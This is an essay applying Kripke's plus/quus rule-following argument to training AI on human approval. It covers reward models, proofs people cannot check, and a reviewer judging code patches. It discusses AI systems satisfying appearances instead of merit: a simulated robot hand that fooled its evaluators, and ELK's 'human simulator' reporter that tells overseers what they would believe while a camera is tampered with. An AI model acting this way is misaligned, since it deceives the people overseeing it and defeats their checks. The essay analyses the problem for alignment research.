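# Which rule do human verdicts express? Extending approval to AI outputs that people cannot check

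## How human approval trains AI systems, and which outputs people cannot check

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make artificial intelligence systems behave as the people who build and use them want. One of its main tools is human approval: people mark a system's outputs as good or bad, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more of what they liked. This works as long as people can tell the good outputs from the bad. But AI systems now write proofs, programs and long analyses that very few people can assess, so the developer has to extend past approvals to cases that no one has judged. More than one rule can fit the same past approvals. In 1982 the American philosopher Saul Kripke drew a similar puzzle about sums from Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule.

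An evaluator is a person whose approval counts. A verdict is her approval or rejection of one output. An extension of approval is a rule that assigns approval or rejection to every output, including those she has never seen.

### From verdicts to a trained system

Suppose a company wants a chatbot that answers letters from customers. It starts with a language model, a program that has already learned from a great deal of text how to continue a piece of writing. The company has the model write two replies to the same letter, and an evaluator picks the better one. After many thousands of such choices the company has a long table of verdicts and uses it to fit a second program, the reward model. This takes in a letter and a reply and returns a single number, the score r. The usual formula turns a difference in scores into a probability that an evaluator prefers reply A to reply B:

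P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 percent chance of being chosen; if their scores are equal, each has a 50 percent chance. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its internal numbers until the formula assigns a high probability to the choices the evaluators made.

In the last step, the chatbot writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of reply more frequent. No person reads most of these replies. The comparisons fix only the differences between scores, which is harmless because adding ten to every score changes no probability. They also don't determine what score a reply should get when it resembles nothing in the table. This matters a great deal, because the reward model scores such a reply anyway and the chatbot is trained on that score.

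*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018), written mostly at DeepMind, set out this scheme as a research programme. The system would learn what to achieve from the user's feedback and work out for itself how to achieve it. One reason for separating the two was that reinforcement learning could take weeks of playing time to master a single Atari game, and no user can comment on every move.

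By 2025, reinforcement learning from human feedback and its variants had become a practical method for aligning language models. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) lists ChatGPT, GPT-4, Gemini, Llama and Claude among the systems whose developers used it. One variant, direct preference optimization, drops the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly to make the preferred reply in each pair more probable. The language model still extrapolates from human verdicts to new outputs, but there is no separate score to inspect. Developers also train on tasks where a program gives the verdict, such as code that has to pass a set of tests, and they use AI models to grade outputs against written guidelines. People still choose the tests and approve the guidelines, so these methods also depend on human approval, though less directly.

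### Alignment as approval

Training on human approval is appealing because nobody has to write human values down. Users often have only an implicit grasp of what they want, as Leike and colleagues point out, and some intentions may have no precise formulation at all. A reader, for example, can usually recognise a good translation without being able to say what makes it good. Hand-written measures have a poor record. BLEU, a formula for scoring machine translation, and the Inception score, a formula for scoring generated images, both give degenerate results when a system optimises them directly.

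The programme also assumes that, for many tasks, judging a result is easier than producing it. If so, people can train systems to do what they could not do themselves. Leike and colleagues have in mind cases like Move 37, which DeepMind's program AlphaGo played in a Go match. No human would have recommended the move, and it turned the game in AlphaGo's favour.

From here it is a short step to making approval the definition of success as well as the means to it. On the approval-based definition of alignment, an AI system is aligned when its outputs are those the relevant evaluator approves or would approve. This is a stronger claim than the one in the 2018 programme. Leike and colleagues ask for agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions, and they treat feedback as evidence of those intentions. Evidence can mislead. If approval is what alignment consists in, there is nothing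 further behind it for a verdict to get wrong, or at least the defender of the definition has to explain what there could be. (Whose approval counts, and how to combine the approval of people who disagree, are separate questions, which the 2018 programme also set aside. One evaluator is enough to raise the problem.)

"Approves or would approve" covers several different views, and a good deal depends on which of them a person holds.

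The simplest version of the approval standard is actual approval, under which an output passes if the evaluator has looked at it and approved it. Everyone can consult the record of her verdicts, but it covers a tiny part of what a widely used system produces, and this version does not settle whether the rest passes. It also counts outputs she approved by mistake as successes.

Predicted approval covers more outputs, because an output passes if the evaluator, as she is now, would approve it if someone showed it to her. A reward model is an attempt to forecast that verdict. The standard has to be the verdict she would give, with the model's score as an estimate of it. If the score were the standard, the reward model could never be wrong about alignment, and a bug in its code would change what alignment is. Her verdict is a problematic standard for outputs she cannot check, such as a two-hundred-page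 proof in a field she does not know. She might decline to answer, or she might approve the proof because it is neatly laid out.

The remaining version appeals to what the evaluator would approve if she had more time, knowledge or ability. This solves the case of the long proof, but it makes the standard depend on a hypothetical evaluator. Whether that is acceptable is a separate question that needs a longer discussion.

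All of these versions give the same verdict on a rude reply to a customer, provided somebody has read it, but they give different verdicts on outputs that the evaluator cannot judge well.

### Outputs that people can and cannot check

An output is checkable if the evaluator can reliably judge its quality with the time and tools at hand. The definition includes "reliably" because people often give verdicts on things they cannot judge well. Lang and Forré retell an early case from 2017, in which researchers were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball and evaluators judged it from video. Sometimes the hand was only between the ball and the camera, but the evaluators believed they were seeing a grasp and approved.

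Lang and Forré model this error with simple mathematics. They describe a stretch of behaviour by its features, each present to some degree, and give each feature a weight for how much the evaluator likes it. The true value of the behaviour is the sum of the weights, each multiplied by the degree to which its feature is present. The evaluator's feedback is the same sum, but calculated with the degrees to which she believes the features are present. The robot hand example needs only one feature, "the ball is in the grip", with weight 1. The real degree is 0 and the believed degree is 1, so the true value is 0 and the feedback is 1. The evaluator was right to want the ball in the grip, and her feedback was wrong because she believed it was there.

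Their remedy is to model the evaluator's beliefs, so that a developer can credit her approval to the grasp she thought she saw instead of to the hovering hand. The basic theory assumes that the modeller already knows which features the behaviour really has and how the evaluator forms her beliefs about them, though a later part allows a broader, less exact model. This knowledge is easy to get for the robot hand, because the simulator stores the ball's position. Nobody has it for a proof attempt that no available person can follow, which is one of their own examples.

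The robot hand also shows that checkability depends on the evaluator and her equipment as much as on the output. With a second camera angle, she could check the grasp. An output is uncheckable if the evaluator has no verdict on it or only an unreliable one. The robot hand is an example of the second kind, because its evaluators judged it without hesitation even though they could not check the grasp.

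Many outputs lie between these, checkable but only at great cost. Research mathematics is full of them. The research institute Epoch AI calls the checking of proofs in ordinary mathematical prose "extremely labor intensive". OpenAI ran an internal model on ten research-level problems in early 2026, and OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) concedes that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review". The cost bears on training as well as on evaluation. The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* quotes a remark that the mathematician Terence Tao made in June 2025 about grading long proofs for reinforcement learning: "You can't hire enough humans to grade those." (He was also arguing that such problems were out of AI's reach in real time, and OpenAI announced a gold-medal score at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad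 within weeks. The remark about graders does not depend on that forecast.)

The difference between outputs that are hard to check and outputs that people cannot check matters for the definition of alignment. When an output is hard to check, one can say how many months and specialists it would take to reach a verdict, so it is natural to let "would approve" mean that verdict. No one can say what it would take to reach a verdict on an output that people cannot check.

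Leike and colleagues assume that outputs are easier to judge than to produce, but they note that this does not hold for answers to yes-or-no questions. If a system is asked whether a famous conjecture is true and returns "yes", the evaluator cannot tell from that word whether the answer is correct. Leike and colleagues therefore recommend that the evaluator also demand an explanation, which is typically easier to judge than to write. In mathematics the explanation is a proof, and developments in 2026 have made that advice somewhat harder to rely on.

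### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. Many, but not all, of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that some of the results without a Lean version could contain errors.

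Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more. Accounts differ on who caught the error. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found the problems in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

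Estimates of how much remains unverified are rough. Infobae, citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42 percent of the main results have a Lean version. Fakti quotes a company representative as saying that about half of the results were released without full verification. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the work to be correct or repairable but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the part without Lean. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through thirty manuscripts close to his own field, number theory. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), seven seemed relevant to him, and only one had a formal verification.

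A manuscript with a Lean proof is checkable, but not by computer alone. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the statement written in Lean. A person still has to judge whether that statement is the one mathematicians cared about, which takes much less work than reading a whole proof. When Epoch AI assembled a test set of 68 open problems, another project had already written 50 of the statements in Lean, and Epoch had an AI system write the other 18. Epoch found nothing wrong with those 18 on first review, but added that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might exist.

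A manuscript without a Lean proof can usually be checked, but only with great effort. Specialists will probably work through the important ones over the coming years. A particular reader, though, may be unable to check a manuscript at all. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague of hers could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Mathematicians also give verdicts on matters that Lean cannot check, such as Buzzard's sense of which results were relevant and the complaint by Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University that some of the texts were slop.

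### What would make a verdict correct

If a mathematician had read the manuscript with the sign error on October 6 and approved it, her verdict would have been wrong because the proof contained a step that does not follow. She would have agreed as soon as someone pointed to the line. It is easy to explain why a verdict is wrong in mathematics, because a proof's validity does not depend on anyone's approval and there is an accepted way to settle it.

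Instead of the proof, the evaluator might be given an AI system's plan for a country's pensions over the next sixty years. The plan draws on millions of records and trades the interests of people now working against those of people not yet born. She reads a summary and finds it persuasive, but nobody can check the plan itself. She will be dead by the time the results are in, and even then no one will know how the alternatives would have gone. If she approves the plan, what would make her approval correct or mistaken?

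Whether it is correct to approve a plan that a rater cannot check presumably depends on her standard for a good plan. The only evidence of that standard is her verdicts on the outputs she could judge, and those verdicts fit some standards on which the plan passes and others on which it fails. Asking how a developer could find out which standard she holds assumes that she holds one of them. The harder question is what, if anything, makes one of these standards the one she has held all along. Kripke raised this question about addition, where it seems as though it should be easy to answer. He asked what makes it true that a person who has only ever added smallish numbers meant addition by "plus", and not some other function that gives the same results for every sum they have done so far.

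## Kripke's argument that past use does not fix a rule

Kripke took his puzzle about "plus" from section 185 of Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), in which a teacher trains a pupil to write series of numbers on command. At the order "+1" he writes 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on, and at "+2" he writes the even numbers. The teacher tests him on numbers up to 1000 and finds no mistakes. When she has him continue the "+2" series past 1000, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012.

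She tells him to look at what he has done. He sees no problem, because he thought this was what he was meant to do, and he may even say he went on in the same way. Repeating the old examples does not help, because his continuation agrees with all of them. Wittgenstein suggests that this pupil naturally understands "+2" as other people would understand "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, 6 up to 3000". He compares the pupil to someone who, when another person points, looks from the fingertip towards the wrist.

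The teacher will say that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein asks what it was for her to mean this. She probably didn't think of that step when she gave the order, and she certainly didn't think of every other step. She may answer that she meant a general instruction, always to write the next number but one, and that all the steps follow from it. But she and the pupil disagree about what follows from it. She can also say, truthfully, that she would have answered "1002" if asked. Wittgenstein grants this, and compares it to a man's claim that he would have jumped into the water if someone had fallen in.

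In section 201 he states the general difficulty that no rule could determine a course of action, "because every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule". Every action can also be made out to conflict with the rule, so it no longer makes sense to talk of obeying or breaking it.

### Plus and quus

Kripke's book *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) moves the difficulty from the odd pupil to an ordinary competent speaker. Suppose a woman has done many sums in her life, but never one with a number as large as 57. (Everyone has some limit like this, because a life contains only finitely many sums. Kripke chose a low one to keep the arithmetic easy.) Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she works it out and says 125. A sceptic then tells her that she should have said 5. He suggests that in the past she used "plus" for a different function, which Kripke calls quus:

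x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Under this definition 20 quus 30 is 50 and 56 quus 56 is 112, just as in addition. But 68 quus 57 is 5, because the numbers are too large for the first line to apply. Even if she had worked through all 3,249 sums of two numbers from 0 to 56, plus and quus would have given the same answer each time. So the sceptic says that if she wants to go on using "plus" as she always has, she ought to answer 5.

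The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* explains that "125" is correct in two senses. It is arithmetically correct because 125 is the sum of 68 and 57, whatever anybody thinks or intends. It is metalinguistically correct, meaning that it is the right answer to "68 + 57" given what the speaker uses "+" for. The sceptic challenges only the metalinguistic claim. Quus is as definite a function as addition, and someone who meant quus by "+" would be right to answer 5.

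Kripke's argument also applies to everyday words, and Verheggen retells his example of one in *Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*. A "tabair" is a chair if it is at the foot of the Eiffel Tower and a table if it is anywhere else. If a speaker has never called anything at the foot of the tower a table, all her past uses of "table" fit the meaning "tabair" equally well. She is unlikely to have thought about the Eiffel Tower when she learned the word.

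### What the sceptic concedes

Kripke calls the sceptic's proposal "absolutely wild" and has no doubt that it is false. But it is logically possible, and if it is false, some fact about the speaker's past must make it false, so the sceptic asks what that fact is.

Kripke lets the speaker cite any fact about her behaviour or her inner life. He grants that she may remember perfectly every sum she has done and every thought that went with it, and he doesn't accuse her of miscalculating. These concessions don't weaken his argument, because it doesn't depend on her having forgotten what she meant. He claims that even a complete list of the facts about her would contain none that made it true that she meant plus rather than quus.

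This makes the question constitutive. It is about what makes a rule the one she means, rather than how anyone could find out which rule that is. Kripke dramatises the point by saying that even an omniscient being would find no fact to separate the two hypotheses, though he calls this being "merely a dramatic device". René Descartes's doubt about dreaming is different. A man who cannot prove that he is awake may not know whether he is sitting by the fire, but there is a fact about whether he is. Kripke's sceptic argues that there is no corresponding fact about what the speaker means by "plus".

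Miller (2024), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, reduces the argument to two premises that mention neither knowledge nor justification:

1. If she means addition by "+", some fact about her mental life, her behavioural dispositions or her social history constitutes her meaning it.
2. No such fact does.

It follows that she does not mean addition by "+".

On Hannah Ginsborg's alternative reading of Kripke, the sceptic first shows that the speaker does not know she ought to say 125, much as Descartes shows that he does not know he is by the fire. The sceptic then adds that nobody means anything by a sign unless she knows how to go on using it. Ginsborg also objects that the standard reading does not explain why the speaker's failure to justify her belief, even with all the evidence before her, should show that there is no fact about what she meant. Miller answers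 that the argument needs only a narrow assumption, that facts about meaning could not stay hidden from someone with unlimited access to the evidence. That seems right for meaning, even if it is wrong for, say, the distant past, because it is hard to imagine what a word's meaning could be if it left no trace in anything the speaker thought, did or was ready to do. Ginsborg's version needs a more doubtful assumption. Tana (2024), in *Claudine Verheggen (ed.), Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, objects that it requires speakers to know that their own use is correct, which is more than ordinary understanding seems to involve. Both versions conclude that there is no fact about what the speaker meant.

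The sceptic begins with the past because he has to use words to state his challenge and so cannot start by denying that they have meaning now. He can soon drop this restriction. If nothing in her past made it the case that she meant plus, then nothing in her present makes it the case that she means plus now, since she could have faced the same challenge at any moment. "Plus" was only an example, so the conclusion is that nobody ever means anything by any word.

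### Green emeralds and foreign languages

Two older puzzles are similar to this one. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) defines an object as grue if it is green before some specified time t and blue thereafter. Let t be the first day of 2050. Every emerald that anyone has examined has been green, so every one also fits the description "grue". The evidence therefore agrees with both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although these imply different colors from 2050 on.

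Goodman's puzzle is about prediction. He asked why past observations support the hypothesis that all emeralds are green and not the hypothesis that all are grue, and he assumed that everyone understands both words. Kripke's sceptic asks whether a speaker who has always said "green" meant green or grue by it. Anyone can find out which hypothesis about emeralds is true by looking at one in 2050 to see whether it has turned blue. But if the speaker is asked for 68 + 57 tomorrow and says 125, her answer does not settle what she meant by "plus" in the past, because the sceptic will reply that she has made a mistake by her own earlier standard.

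W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, came closer to Kripke's conclusion. In 1960 he argued that two manuals for translating a foreign language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, yet disagree about what their sentences mean, and that no further fact would make one manual right. This is the indeterminacy of translation. But Quine allowed only publicly observable behaviour as evidence, so a reader who believes that meaning is something in the mind can reject his starting point. She can't make the same objection to Kripke's sceptic, because he invites her to look inside her mind and predicts that she will find nothing there that settles what she meant.

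### What an answer has to do

Kripke sets two conditions for an answer. The first, the extensionality condition, requires the proposed fact to pick out the right verdict in every case, not only past ones. If a fact makes it true that someone means addition by "+", it has to pick out 4 for 2 + 2, 110 for 55 + 55, and also 125 for 68 + 57. A fact that does not determine the answers for large numbers, or that fits quus equally well, fails. Few philosophers dispute this condition, since a word that could be applied correctly to anything would mean nothing in particular.

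The normativity condition is the demand that an answer show what the speaker ought to do, and not only what she will do. Kripke puts it in terms of directions. Whatever fact she cites must somehow contain the directions that tell her what to say in each new case, or else her "125" is an arbitrary response. "The relation of meaning and intention to future action is normative, not descriptive", he writes. An allergy shows why this asks for more than a perfect match. Suppose a man sneezes whenever a cat comes near him and at no other time. His sneezes track cats exactly, but if he sneezed at a dog one day he wouldn't be making a mistake about anything. When the speaker says "5" to 68 + 57, and she means addition, she is making a mistake. (How much Kripke's condition should require, and whether meaning really carries obligations, is a matter of dispute.)

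### The facts Kripke rejects

The most obvious candidate is her past behaviour, the sums she has done. It fails the extensionality condition because she has done only finitely many sums, and her answers to all of them agree with quus.

She is likely to protest that she learned addition as a method that covers every number, not from a list of examples. To add x and y, one counts out x marbles, then y marbles, pushes the two heaps together and counts the result. Kripke's sceptic replies that by "count" she may have meant "quount". To quount a heap is to count it in the ordinary way, unless it was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. All her past counting fits this meaning too. If she explains "count" in other words, the sceptic can reinterpret those words, and so on without end.

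Kripke's argument depends more on this regress of interpretations than on any other step. Because of the regress, nothing that guides her only by being understood can fix the rule, whether it is a sentence, a formula or a diagram in her head. A traveller who is unsure how to read a signpost gets no help from a second sign explaining the first unless he can already read the second. Wittgenstein had made the same point in section 198: "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets".

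Even if meaning addition were an experience with its own special feel, which she knew by looking inward, Kripke argues that the experience wouldn't tell her whether to say 125 or 5. A peculiar headache every time she thought of the "+" sign wouldn't tell her either. It is also doubtful that any such experience exists. Wittgenstein collects cases of being guided: a blindfolded man is led by the hand across a playing field, a dancer follows a partner, a walker keeps to a track through a field. He finds no experience common to all of them. When he copies a doodle and lets it guide him, he notices nothing special while he is doing it, and only afterwards feels that there must have been something.

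A mental image does not fix a rule either. If a man hears "red" and picks out the colour whose image comes to mind, Wittgenstein asks how he knows which colour the image shows. Like a sentence, an image has to be applied, and it can be applied in more than one way.

She might instead say that by "+" she means whatever function an adding machine computes, or that there is such a machine in her head. If the machine is a program, it is one more set of instructions, which the sceptic can reinterpret. If it is a physical device, it can handle only numbers up to a certain size, and it can go wrong. Wittgenstein notes that people who talk as if all of a machine's movements were already in it forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt. When a calculator shows 5 for 68 + 57, its owner can call it faulty because she knows that its maker intended it to add. But then the maker's intention fixes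 the function, and the sceptic can ask the maker the same question.

At this point she may refuse to explain meaning in terms of anything else. She may say that meaning addition is a state of its own kind, not an experience, a disposition or anything else on the list. Kripke concedes that this reply may be impossible to refute, but he calls it desperate because it leaves the state a mystery. Above all, it doesn't explain how a single state of a finite mind could determine the right answer to infinitely many sums. This is probably the most contested of his rejections. The explanations he would have accepted also stop somewhere, only a little later than this one, and a good many philosophers now defend some version of the reply.

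The German logician Gottlob Frege offers a more elaborate way out. He held that an expression has a sense, an abstract object that exists independently of anyone's mind and that everyone who understands the expression grasps. The sense of "+" determines addition for all numbers and has no physical parts that could fail, so it easily meets the extensionality condition. But if one sense determines addition, presumably another determines quus, and something about the speaker has to make it true that she grasped the first. Whatever is in her mind when she grasps it, such as an idea or a formula, can be reinterpreted in the same way as before.

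The two candidates with the strongest later defences are that the speaker is disposed to give the sum when asked for it, and that addition is a simpler hypothesis about her than quus. Kripke rejected both, and he discussed dispositions at the greatest length. According to Verheggen, philosophers then devoted much effort to rescuing the dispositional answer. In the volume Verheggen edited, James Shaw defends a view related to the appeal to simplicity, that the speaker meant addition because it is the most regular way of continuing her good past answers.

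### Whose argument it is

Kripke called the sceptic's conclusion "insane and intolerable". He then offered, on Wittgenstein's behalf, a "sceptical solution". It concedes that no fact about a speaker determines what she means, and explains talk of meaning through her agreement with her community.

Kripke neither claimed that the argument was faithful to Wittgenstein nor endorsed it as his own view. He offered it as "Wittgenstein's argument as it struck Kripke, as it presented a problem for him". Verheggen reports that the first wave of commentators rejected his interpretation almost unanimously. Their main evidence is the paragraph after the paradox in section 201, where Wittgenstein says that the paradox rests on a misunderstanding. He says that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they call obeying the rule and going against it. On this view,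 Wittgenstein was exposing the bad assumption that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, and he never believed that he had a sceptical problem to solve. Werhane accuses Kripke of cutting section 201 short. A minority disagree, among them Sauvé (1994), who argues in *Wittgenstein, Kripke et le paradoxe des règles (II)* that Kripke is right about at least some of Wittgenstein's most important views on rules. Von Kutschera, in *Kripke's Doubts About Meaning*, thinks the interpretation is incorrect but discusses the paradox anyway, as most of the later literature has done, because the speaker still has to answer the sceptic's question even if Wittgenstein never asked it.

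## The same argument applied to an evaluator's verdicts

Suppose a software company employs a reviewer who approves or rejects patches, which are sets of changes to a program. She finds every flaw in any patch of up to 500 lines, and she never objects to code that has none. The company uses 1,000 of her verdicts, all on short patches, to train an AI system that writes code. The system then submits a patch of 50,000 lines.

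The evaluator can't check the 50,000-line patch with the time and tools she has, because the longest patch she can handle is 500 lines. Some flaws appear only when two distant lines interact, and a 500-line patch has 124,750 pairs of lines, while a 50,000-line patch has about 1.25 billion. If the company wants to judge the long patch by the standard behind her past verdicts, it has to say what that standard was.

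The obvious candidate is "approve if there is no flaw". This is a merit rule, which approves an output if and only if it is in fact good by the evaluator's standard. Another candidate is "approve if the reviewer would find no flaw". This is an appearance rule, which approves an output if and only if it would look good to the evaluator. The two rules always agree on short patches, because the reviewer finds a flaw in them exactly when there is one. But suppose that line 212 of the long patch frees memory that line 41,007 still uses, which can crash the program, and that the reviewer would miss this. Then the merit rule rejects the patch and the appearance rule approves it.

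Two rules are rivals if they both agree with every verdict given on checkable outputs but disagree with each other about some uncheckable ones. The rival most like quus is a length rule, "approve if there is no flaw and the patch has at most 500 lines", in which 500 is the cutoff, as 57 is in Kripke's example.

| Patch | Merit rule | Appearance rule | Length rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lines, no flaw | approve | approve | approve |
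| 300 lines, one flaw | reject | reject | reject |
| 50,000 lines, no flaw | approve | approve | reject |
| 50,000 lines, a flaw she would find | reject | reject | reject |
| 50,000 lines, a flaw she would miss | reject | approve | reject |

Her record contains only patches like those in the top two rows, where the columns are the same.

Kripke's speaker can at least reply that nobody has ever meant quus, but the reviewer can't make a similar reply, because people do follow all three of these rules. A company that releases code once a reviewer approves it is following an appearance rule, whatever it hopes to achieve. A cautious bank might well refuse any patch too long for its staff to read. The simulated hand that hovered between the ball and the camera had also learned to satisfy an appearance rule.

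### How little the verdicts settle

Suppose there are ten long patches that the reviewer cannot check. An extension of approval assigns each one approval or rejection, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to extend her record to these ten, all consistent with every verdict she has given. Another ten thousand verdicts on short patches would leave the number at 1,024, because none of them concerns the ten long patches. A reliable verdict on one of the ten would cut it to 512, but she has no reliable verdicts on patches she cannot check. With thirty long patches instead of ten, there are more than a billion extensions.

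The count of 1,024 overstates the problem, because most of these combinations of verdicts match no rule that anyone would think of. One of them approves the first, fourth and ninth patches and rejects the rest for no reason. If we could justify ignoring all such combinations, only a handful would remain, but they would still include the merit rule and the appearance rule. If the evaluator would overlook flaws in three of the ten patches, the two rules differ on those three.

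A developer might hope that the verdicts at least make one of the two more probable. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, gives

posterior odds = prior odds × P(verdicts if she follows the merit rule) / P(verdicts if she follows the appearance rule)

The prior odds are how much more likely one rule seemed before she gave any verdicts, and the posterior odds are how much more likely it seems afterwards. Suppose the developer starts out thinking the merit rule three times as likely, and the reviewer has a 1 percent chance of clicking the wrong button on any patch, whichever rule she follows. If she never misclicked, each rule gives her 1,000 verdicts the same probability, 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.00004. The fraction is therefore 1, and the odds are still 3 to 1. More verdicts of the same kind would not change them. If the developer is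 right to favour the merit rule, his reason must come from something other than the verdicts.

This result depends on the reviewer's perfect record with short patches. Suppose she had approved one flawed short patch because she overlooked the flaw. The appearance rule gives that approval a probability of 0.99, and the merit rule gives it 0.01, so the odds, which were 3 to 1 for the merit rule, become 33 to 1 against it.

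This calculation is a little unfair to her. A reviewer who means to approve only flawless code still has to look for the flaws, and she will miss some. If the developer includes that in his hypothesis about her, the hypothesis also gives the mistaken approval a probability of 0.99, and the odds go back to 3 to 1. So the mistake counts against the merit rule as a description of which buttons she presses, but not as an account of what she was trying to do. Unfortunately, training on her verdicts rewards a system for predicting which buttons she presses.

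### The direct translator and the human simulator

The best-known pair of rival rules in AI research comes from the Alignment Research Center. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show next, given its footage so far and a proposed series of actions. People watch the forecast and judge whether the diamond looks safe, and the system searches for actions whose forecasts they judge to be good.

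Many of these plans are too complicated for people to follow. A plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the forecast footage would still look excellent. But the predictor could hardly forecast that footage correctly unless its calculations included the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore consider adding a second part, the reporter, which uses those calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People train the reporter on scenes simple enough that they are sure of the answer, and hope it will still answer honestly about scenes they can't follow.

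At least two different reporters would pass this training. The direct translator answers with what the human should believe, by converting the predictor's picture of the world into human terms. For instance, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while people think only in terms of "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator then looks up where the diamond is and picks the human description that fits. The human simulator uses only the footage and the list of actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

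In the training scenes these are the same, so the two reporters get the same loss, the number that training minimizes. They differ when a robber feeds the camera a false picture that nobody could detect. The direct translator then says the diamond is not there, and the human simulator says it is. The human simulator follows an appearance rule. The direct translator comes close to a merit rule, but it can report only what the predictor has worked out, so it is wrong wherever the predictor is.

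*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, an essay for general readers, illustrates the second kind of reporter with a chatbot that tells people what they are most likely to believe. A user asks it for a superintelligent insight, is told that his "outgroup" causes all problems, and is delighted. The essay points out that even if the trainers never make a mistake, the AI has no reason to prefer telling the truth to telling people what they think is true.

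If the trainers make mistakes, the human simulator has an advantage, as the appearance rule did after the reviewer's one oversight. Christiano and colleagues remark that it is "in some sense the correct way to produce labels", because the labels came from people watching videos. A reporter that copies those people's errors has a lower loss than one that answers correctly. One remedy would be to penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, so that an honest reporter is not penalised for disagreeing on doubtful points. Christiano and colleagues leave most of this problem aside, because they think there are promising ways to deal with errors and because even perfect labels would not distinguish the two reporters.

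Better data doesn't separate them permanently either. Christiano and colleagues consider having a person operate the vault himself, try to fool an observer, and then label the scene, since he knows what he did. Suppose there are a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software that a person could find, and he exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates that observer will fail on this scene. A reporter that imitates an observer who checks all hundred will pass, and will fail only on an attack that uses some fact about transistors that no human knows. If AI assistants teach people that fact, the same problem arises with whatever they still don't know. Similarly, if the speaker in Kripke's example has added numbers up to a million, the sceptic can replace 57 with a million. And if the company buys tools that let the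 reviewer check 5,000 lines, the appearance rule will agree with the merit rule up to 5,000 lines.

None of this shows how likely training is to produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues play a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other looks for any case, however unlikely, in which it fails. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly, since translating what the predictor has already computed may be the most natural way to answer. They then look for a structural feature, such as simplicity, that training could use to favour the direct translator.

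### What the system learned and what the reviewer meant

When the 50,000-line patch crashes the company's program, people may want to know several things about the rule:

- Which rule did the AI system acquire?
- Which rule do the reviewer's verdicts express?
- Is there any fact about which rule they express?

An engineer could run experiments to partly determine what the system acquired, such as asking it about patches with hidden flaws that she knows the reviewer would miss. Suppose she finds that it follows the appearance rule perfectly. This is a failure only if the reviewer's verdicts expressed a different rule. If they expressed the merit rule, the system learned the wrong rule from them. If there is no fact about which rule they expressed, the company may be unhappy with the system, but it can't say that the system misunderstood the reviewer. Even if the reviewer plainly meant the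 merit rule, the system may still have learned the appearance rule.

Christiano and colleagues are concerned with what the reporter learns. They restrict themselves to what they call the narrow version of the problem, which covers only questions with an unambiguous answer. Whether the diamond is in the room doesn't depend on how anyone uses words in odd cases, so the direct translator is right, the human simulator is wrong, and the difficulty is to get the first rather than the second. They also describe a few cases outside this limit. In one, the people in charge believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, while an AI system knows that it comes from viruses. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and someone asks the system whether there was miasma. Christiano and colleagues lean towards yes, because the pattern that people have been calling miasma has something real behind it, but towards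 no if someone had poisoned the people on the guest list. They add that deciding how the system should answer is a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning. It is doubtful whether any fact settles what the questioner's word covers in this case.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) addresses the first question by applying Kripke's quus argument to language models. Its tests use addition and statements about all the members of a sequence, because both have a clear procedure for finding the right answer. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, can take in only a limited stretch of text, so its training covers only contexts up to some size. The paper accepts that designers can build in a tendency towards the correct rule, but denies that this gives a model the ability to follow rules in general. The choice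 of tasks avoids the difficulty about the reviewer. Everyone knows what the testers mean by "+", so the testers know which answers to count as errors on long sums. To test approval in the same way, they would need a correct verdict on the long patch for comparison.

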